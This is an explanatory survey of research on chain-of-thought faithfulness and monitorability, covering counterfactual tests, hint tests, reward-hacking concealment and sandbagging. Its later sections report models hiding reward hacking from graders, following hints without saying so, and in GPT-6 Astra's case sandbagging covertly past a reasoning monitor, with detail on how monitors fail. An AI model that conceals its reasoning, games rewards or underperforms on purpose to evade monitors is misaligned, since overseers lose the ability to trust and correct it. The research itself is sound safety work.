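1. It runs the model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response misstates the range. This question stays fixed from then on.
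3. An AI agent thinks of possible causes and edits the prompt to test them, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the original model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A further model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For their main dataset, Karvonen and colleagues kept only explanations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

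Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs. The agent then renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, after which the error occurred in 1 of 30 runs. If the names made no difference, a drop this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred billion tries. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying too heavily on names that suggest a range.

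This is strong evidence that the names drove the error, though the claim is about probabilities, since Gemma got the range right four times with the original names and wrong once without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's account of such cases, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Nobody can be sure that different names would have corrected any particular one of Gemma's 26 wrong answers, but they would have reduced the chance of an error from about 87% to about 3%.

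The experiment doesn't show whether Gemma never did the arithmetic or did it and then went with the names anyway. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations describe behaviour, not internal computation. They also expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so when they use CHIVE to evaluate activation-reading tools or models' predictions about themselves, they rely only on the measured results of the edits. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as failing to change it if the rate moved by 15 or less.

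The Gemma case is also unusual in having such a clear cause. Some behaviour changes for no apparent reason. For example, slightly rewording a prompt can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out cases like this, and report that more capable models produce fewer oddities with a concrete cause. CHIVE therefore shows that researchers can explain some model behaviour in this way, but not that they could explain a typical answer.

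### When a counterfactual test misleads

Suppose the script had also included a comment saying that the function "returns a number up to max". The table gives invented error counts, out of 30 runs, for three ways the names and the comment might have worked.

| What causes the error | Original | Names changed | Comment deleted | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names alone | 26 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
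| The names and comment together | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 26 | 26 | 26 | 1 |

In the second row, the names and the comment both caused the error, so an explanation that mentions only one of them is true but incomplete. The third row is a case of overdetermination. The standard example in philosophy is a man whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. He would have died even if any one of them had not fired, so removing one assassin at a time would make it look as if none of them had killed him. Someone who changed only the names would likewise find no effect and might wrongly rule them out. That result shows only that the error did not depend on the names while the comment was there. To learn more, they would have to make both edits at once, and testing combinations quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible causes grows.

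A backup cause would produce the same numbers. In Lewis's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first shoot. The first assassin killed the dictator, but without her the second would have done so. This is called preemption, and it differs from overdetermination because only one of the two did the killing. Barez and colleagues describe a similar "Hydra effect" in language models, in which blocking one route leads another to take over. They treat a written step as causally irrelevant if the model reaches the same answer without it. That is too strong a conclusion if the backup starts only when the step is missing, since the step may have produced the answer whenever it was there.

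Lewis solved the assassins case by looking at the events in between. By the time the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has decided not to fire, so the death depends on that bullet. A researcher with access to a model's activations could try something similar, by interfering with the main route when it is too late for the backup to start. This method doesn't always work. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock is already on its way, so the bottle's breaking never depends on Suzy's rock.

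Lewis later proposed changing a cause slightly instead of removing it. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, while a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Similarly, if a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance, one can find out whose order they are following by having the major shout something else. Critics point out that Billy's throw would also have mattered if he had thrown early enough, so the theory needs a limit on the size of the change.

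For written reasoning, this is a good argument for altering steps as well as deleting them. If the model has memorised the triangle's perimeter, it may answer 30 even after someone deletes the line about the third side. If someone instead changes the 13 to 14 and the model answers 31, it is using the line. An answer of 30 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the line, or it may have detected the error and corrected it, in which case it might well have relied on the correct line.

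Overdetermination and preemption can hide a real cause, and an edit that changes two things at once can make something look like a cause when it isn't. In CHIVE, a model checks the edits for this problem, and it flagged about 10% of them. Some tested several factors together, and others had accidentally changed something else in a long conversation. Even the renaming in the Gemma case changed more than one thing, since "a" and "b" are both shorter and less misleading than "max" and "min". The other names the agent tried help rule out length as the explanation. "Upper" and "lower" are longer than the originals and still caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" are longer still and did not.

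Edits to a chain of thought nearly always have this problem, because deleting or rewriting a step can produce text that the model would never have written. Barez and colleagues warn that the model's answer may then change because the text is strange, not because the step mattered, and they consider telling the two apart an open problem. One partial check is to reword the same step just as heavily without changing its meaning. If that also changes the answer, the original edit is poor evidence that the step's content drove the answer.

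## Whether the written chain of thought produces the answer

Researchers mainly use two kinds of test to study how a model's chain of thought relates to its answer. In a hint test, they plant a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In a perturbation test, they keep the prompt the same and cut, corrupt or reword the reasoning, then see whether the answer changes. A chain of thought can do well on one test and badly on the other, because hint tests can show that the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, while perturbation tests can show whether the reasoning itself influenced it.

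### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made hint tests well known. The prompts contained a bias, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted to fit the bias, while their written reasoning gave other reasons. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that, because none of the chains mentions the bias, comparing similar cases with and without it comes close to holding the reasoning constant. If the answer still changes, the bias must be affecting it by a route other than the written reasoning. But two chains that both omit the bias can still support different options, so the comparison doesn't fully hold the reasoning constant.

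Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four of their six kinds of hint were an opinion from an authority, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The other two pointed to the answer through the grading system or through information the model was not supposed to have.

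*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When training rewards led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

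Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which the chain of thought mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for the two earlier models do not apply to all reasoning models. The rate also varies with the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

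Some of the variation comes from how the rates are measured. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to an authority, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. A rate of 40% in one study therefore can't be compared directly with 50% in another that classifies responses differently.

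### What an omission leaves open

A failed hint test shows that the written reasoning omits something that affected the answer, since the model answered differently without the hint but never mentioned it in the reasoning. Someone who relied on the text for a full list of influences would be misled, but the rest of the text may still have affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this directly, mostly on three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with three kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another gave the option in metadata, and the third marked it with black squares. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every combination of model, hint and dataset.

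They then separated the effect a hint has directly from the effect it has through the reasoning. Write x for the plain question and x_h for the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability the model then gives to the hinted answer, the average effects are:

- Direct effect: E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]
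- Indirect effect: E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

To measure a hint's direct effect on a model's answer, researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but give the model the reasoning it wrote with the hint present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this second piece of reasoning never mentions the hint, and that the model gives the hinted option a 10% chance with neither the hint nor that reasoning, 35% with only the hint, and 50% with only that reasoning. The direct effect is 25 points and the indirect effect is 40, so most of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning.

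With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. But in one larger model, Qwen3-32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint in view made the hinted answer less likely.

These results show that the text can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. This is only a limited defence of the text, because text can help to cause an answer without revealing where the answer came from, as in the triangle problem with the false statement. A chain that argues for option B and concludes that the answer is B will presumably push the model towards B, whatever made the model write it.

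Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. They generated 128 chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% by k = 16. For the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose in the small models as k grew. So some models can mention some hints, but this is little help to a reader with only one chain. The measurements are rough, because the AI judge that looked for mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. The researchers reran two other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

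### Thinking text and final answers

Most users see the model's answer but not its raw reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 responses in which one of the same 12 models had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of responses |
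|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an extreme case, with a keyword in the thinking text of 93% of its 819 responses and in none of its answers. Across models, keywords appeared in both places most often when the models followed the professor's hint, at 58.8% of responses. When the hint came from information they weren't supposed to have, 62.7% of responses had keywords only in the thinking text.

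The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but the keyword list also includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". A thinking text thousands of tokens long can easily contain one by accident, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention anything. Young also counted every response that matched the hint, which could include mistakes the model would have made anyway. Even so, someone who reads only the answers will miss many influences that appear in the thinking text. Young suspects the gap is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception.

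### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the standard perturbation tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. When they instead inserted a mistake and let the model continue, the tasks ranked in nearly the same order.

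Replacing the whole chain with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain why reasoning helped this model, although later experiments found that filler can help some models. Rewording the chain also made little difference, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden useful information.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model worked out its answers. Their tests could therefore show that an answer did not depend on the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning faithfully described that process when the answer did depend on it.

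### Reasoning the model cannot do without

Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach an answer, even if the model ignores it otherwise. They distinguished between rationalisation and computation. A model that is rationalising has already determined its answer, so it need not write down the true reason. But if the answer takes more computation than a single forward pass allows, Korbak and colleagues' architectural argument applies, and a monitor can read the working.

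METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a similar position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Young summarises it as the view that thinking text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites both METR and Emmons for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. This finding doesn't contradict Chen's results, because simple hints take almost no reasoning to follow.

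*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes how Emmons and colleagues tested the argument on Google's Gemini models. Some GPQA questions came with a simple hint, a wrong answer in the surrounding metadata. Others came with a complex hint, a rule the model had to compute to get the wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints, frequently without mentioning them. They followed complex hints only about as often as expected by chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the working.

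Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model they picked 60 questions that it could usually answer. They measured how often the model followed a hint without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models, 5 points for GPT-5.5, and highest at 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which had a different type of complex hint. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always mentioned them.

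GPT-5.5's drop from 38 points to 5 is the most convincing of these results, since models like gpt-oss-120b started so low that they had little room to fall. Dhoot and colleagues also can't tell whether the models were unable to work out the complex hints silently or just less inclined to follow them after spelling them out. A monitor benefits either way, but only the first explanation supports the claim that the models had to work out the hints in writing.

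Models also differ in what they need to write down. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model could work out a hint with and without reasoning. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12. One model may therefore have to write out a calculation that another can mostly do silently, so developers can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

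The models usually mentioned the hint they followed, even when they could have used it silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it did not exceed 30% for any pairing of model and hint type, even where reasoning added little to accuracy. That is reassuring for anyone monitoring current models, but it means that some of the openness is a habit rather than a necessity. Dhoot and colleagues warn that the habit might not survive if developers trained a model against a monitor.

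### Corrupting a step on easy and hard tasks

If models depend on their written reasoning only for hard problems, a mistake in it should harm their answers more on those problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They started with chains that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could then ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

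Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, compared with 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered calculations on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two. They therefore also inserted false statements on GSM8K, which Gemma followed only 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, which it followed 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of error were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts".

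Difficulty clearly matters, though probably less than the headline figures suggest. Two people checked a random sample of responses and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automated labels. The rate was still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%).

The result is harder to interpret for reasoning models. The one Jia and Mu tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, followed errors only 5.1% of the time on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute these low rates to a checking habit acquired in training. If so, the rates don't show that the model ignores its reasoning.

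The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning on easy tasks is "decorative", as Jia and Mu call it. Suppose Gemma sees a 7 where it had written a 2, continues with the correct calculation and gets the right answer. The altered step didn't determine the answer, but the correct steps the model wrote afterwards may have helped. To show that the whole chain was decorative, one would have to remove all of it, as Lanham and colleagues did.

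### Writing on after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They use the term performative reasoning for cases in which a model is already strongly confident but goes on writing as though it were still working the problem out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and at each point in a chain tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

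- A probe read the activations up to that point. Probes that looked at only one token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combines information from all the tokens so far.
- They stopped the model and made it answer immediately, as in Lanham's truncation test.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini could not identify the answer until much later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement over the chain was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so that model's reasoning seems to have been partly performative even on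 hard questions.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe was over 90% confident in option B before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe became about 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2, but the question was about Python 3. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. High confidence early on therefore doesn't prove that the remaining text is useless, because that text may be a check that happens to find nothing wrong.

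Across many questions, though, much of the text makes little difference. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions once the probe reached 95% confidence, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

They also counted the steps where the model appeared to change its mind, for example by backtracking or announcing a realisation. In MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, these made up 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments are genuine. The difference suggests that they reflect real uncertainty, but they were still nearly half as common when the probe stayed confident. They also didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't take an individual "wait" as a sign that the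 answer is changing.

### Which steps matter

Even when a chain of thought affects the answer, it can be hard to tell which steps are responsible. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. At one point the model writes that it may have made an error in the setup and should check again, and later that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two statements look equally important, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

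To measure this, Du and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from each point in its chain and counted how often it reached the same final answer. If V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a, then the step's advantage is:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run with its long reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

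Larger Qwen models then tried to pick out the important steps from the text. On the scale used to score these judges, guessing gets about 0.02, and measurement noise limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on chains that led to a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those that led to the right one. People with expertise in maths might do better than these models, but the results give little reason to think anyone can find the decisive step in a correct solution by reading it.

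A step with no advantage can still be necessary. In a simple logic problem, a capable model might write the same intermediate result on every run. That step has no advantage, because the model was always going to write it and so writing it doesn't raise the chance of the final answer. But a perturbation test that replaces the result with a false one might well change the answer. The low share of consequential steps therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% could be deleted.

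Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time in its reasoning mode, 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the share of answers agreeing with it from 37% to 95%. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. In most of the responses with the cue, no step measurably changed the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue. Such a response could pass a hint test by acknowledging the cue's influence, even though writing the acknowledgement had no measurable effect on the answer.

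## What makes written reasoning more or less informative

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They gave two reasons why a model might write down what an overseer needs to see. On a hard task, it may have to, because it can't do all the work in its activations. On an easier task, it may tend to do so even when it doesn't have to. They called these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud, and warned that both could weaken.

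They were partly worried about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary English. Developers might also start scoring the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Even if they didn't, training a model to make its answers look good could have the same effect on its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might also let models do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

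### Grading how the reasoning looks

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and mentions this in its chain of thought. If developers score only the code, mentioning the cheating doesn't lower the model's score. If they also score the reasoning for looking honest, the model can raise that score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Both changes earn the same score, so training can reinforce either one.

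How much a reader can learn from an innocent-looking chain depends on this ratio:

P(innocent-looking chain | no cheating) / P(innocent-looking chain | cheating)

An innocent-looking chain of thought is good evidence that a model did not cheat if the model produces such chains much more often when it doesn't cheat than when it does. Training every chain to look innocent pushes these two rates towards being equal, and if they are equal, the chain is no evidence either way.

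Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words connected with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If we simplify by assuming that honest solutions never mention hacking, the ratio above fell from about 9 to less than 3. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

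OpenAI has a rule against scoring a model's reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid its first reasoning model's chains of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from this kind of pressure. The rule is getting harder to keep because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. OpenAI has also broken the rule by accident. It concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

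*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that scoring the reasoning can make it more informative if the text that scores well also leads the model to a better answer. For example, a model that has to track a long series of coin flips does better if it writes down each result. The paper tests its theory on models trained with different pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the output. The theory correctly predicted which pairs would harm monitorability.

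### How much a monitor learns from the reasoning

To track any decline, developers need a way to measure monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in which one model does a task and another, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Some work like hint tests, where the monitor has to tell whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which of a few possible solutions the model used, or determine whether the output has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests.

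The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the positives and clears 90% of the negatives scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it doesn't clear any of the negatives.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. They also did better when the model reasoned longer. The main exception was Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is telling users what they want to hear. Monitorability was very low on that test.

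OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in training and then changed little, which seemed to ease one of Korbak's worries. But two runs is a small sample, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the early gain depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

In OpenAI's comparison, larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get nearly the same performance with more reasoning to read. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

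Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped monitors. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying. Monitors that saw only the reply gained less, so the models revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning.

### Control over the chain of thought

A chain of thought is less trustworthy if the model can easily reshape it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability, which it calls CoT controllability. The test set, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

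Across 13 models, the share of reasoning chains that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The reasoning often included statements that the model was failing to comply, but the failures continued. The share was somewhat higher for larger models and lower when models reasoned for longer. In one small openly available model, reinforcement learning reduced the share by more than a factor of ten.

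OpenAI saw this as good news for monitoring but acknowledged that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Testing whether a model can follow a user's instruction about lowercase letters is also only an indirect way to test whether a model with bad aims could disguise them, which is what an overseer cares about. Cheng later reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more control than OpenAI's models, and that nobody had known this when Gemini was released because CoT-Control did not yet exist.

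### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought got less information from Astra than from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra's chains were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly disappeared among longer chains of equal length.

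It remained in a few evaluations, including one that tests whether a patient's opinion influences a medical answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer chains gave what looked like independent reasons. Its final answers did acknowledge the opinion more often than Sol's. Young had found that other models' answers almost never revealed an influence that their reasoning left out, so this is an unusual case where reading the answer may help.

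The system card also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

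The time horizon is how long a person would need to solve a competition problem that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. AISI warns that the figure for Astra may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The two sets of control scores differ because they come from different tests, but both rose sharply. When OpenAI asked for reasoning in alternating upper- and lowercase letters, GPT-5.5 wrote at length about the instruction and then did not follow it, while Astra followed it from the first word. Both models got the right answer.

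AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. This is a mild version of the drift away from ordinary English that Korbak and colleagues predicted.

None of this shows that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Missed cases could explain part of the difference, because on OpenAI's evaluations even monitors that saw the reasoning, actions and answers together generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

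Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such measurements, and Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki was a co-author. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the decline serious but said that Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* accuses the company of playing down how much has been lost. OpenAI's reassurance covers only tasks that need written reasoning, and Astra needs it for fewer tasks than Sol does.

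### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes. It used two proxies for monitorability:

- No-CoT capability is how well a model can do tasks without writing any reasoning. The higher it is, the fewer tasks require the model to think out loud.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control properties of its reasoning text. The higher it is, the less a reader can assume that the text shows how the model would normally reason.

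No-CoT capability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. To predict what follows "36 + 27 + 14 =", a model has to do the sum in a single forward pass, which may be why better prediction goes with better silent reasoning.

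This is awkward for developers because the first stage of training mainly aims to lower perplexity. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that the relationship is consistent across models and that all leading companies should publish it for their own models.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. In March, it had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in a small model, so the effect evidently depends on the model or the training. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

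Both proxies measure what a model could leave out or change rather than what it actually does leave out or change, and the models that Dhoot and colleagues tested usually wrote down more than they had to. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's own pre-release tests of new models support this conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

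### Running the layers more than once

Much of the public argument about Astra concerned its architecture. If the press reports are right that it is a looped transformer, it has what researchers call recurrent depth. Write F for one run through the layers and h₀ for the activations at the start. With R loops, the model computes

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h_R = F(h_{R−1})

and chooses the token from h_R. A 60-layer model that loops twice does as many successive layer computations per token as a 120-layer model, with half as many layers' worth of weights. A calculation that used to need a written intermediate step may then fit in before the next token.

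TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes a report in The Information that the technique obscures "some or all" of the model's reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) connects Astra with "neuralese", or reasoning in dense numbers instead of words. The technique clearly doesn't obscure all of Astra's reasoning, since both OpenAI and AISI read its chains of thought. Some reasoning is hidden in every language model, so the question is how much more looping hides.

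OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. But recurrent depth (looping) should mainly affect no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without written reasoning, and OpenAI's November study lists architectural changes among the causes of that capability. According to the system card, Astra's greater controllability went along with its greater no-CoT capability, so looping or better pretraining could have contributed to both. Pachocki attributes the models' improved silent reasoning to pretraining, while draganover thinks looping adds to the effect of lower perplexity.

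The loops and better pretraining probably both reduced monitorability, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer could stop using loops without giving up better pretraining, but this would recover little of the lost monitorability if pretraining is mostly responsible.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the system card, a monitor that sees only the model's actions can't easily tell sandbagging from a lack of ability, so the model's reasoning matters a great deal. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI treated a wrong answer as deliberate if the model got the same question right without the instruction.

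One monitor read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which received the whole record except the instruction to underperform, caught almost none of either model's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

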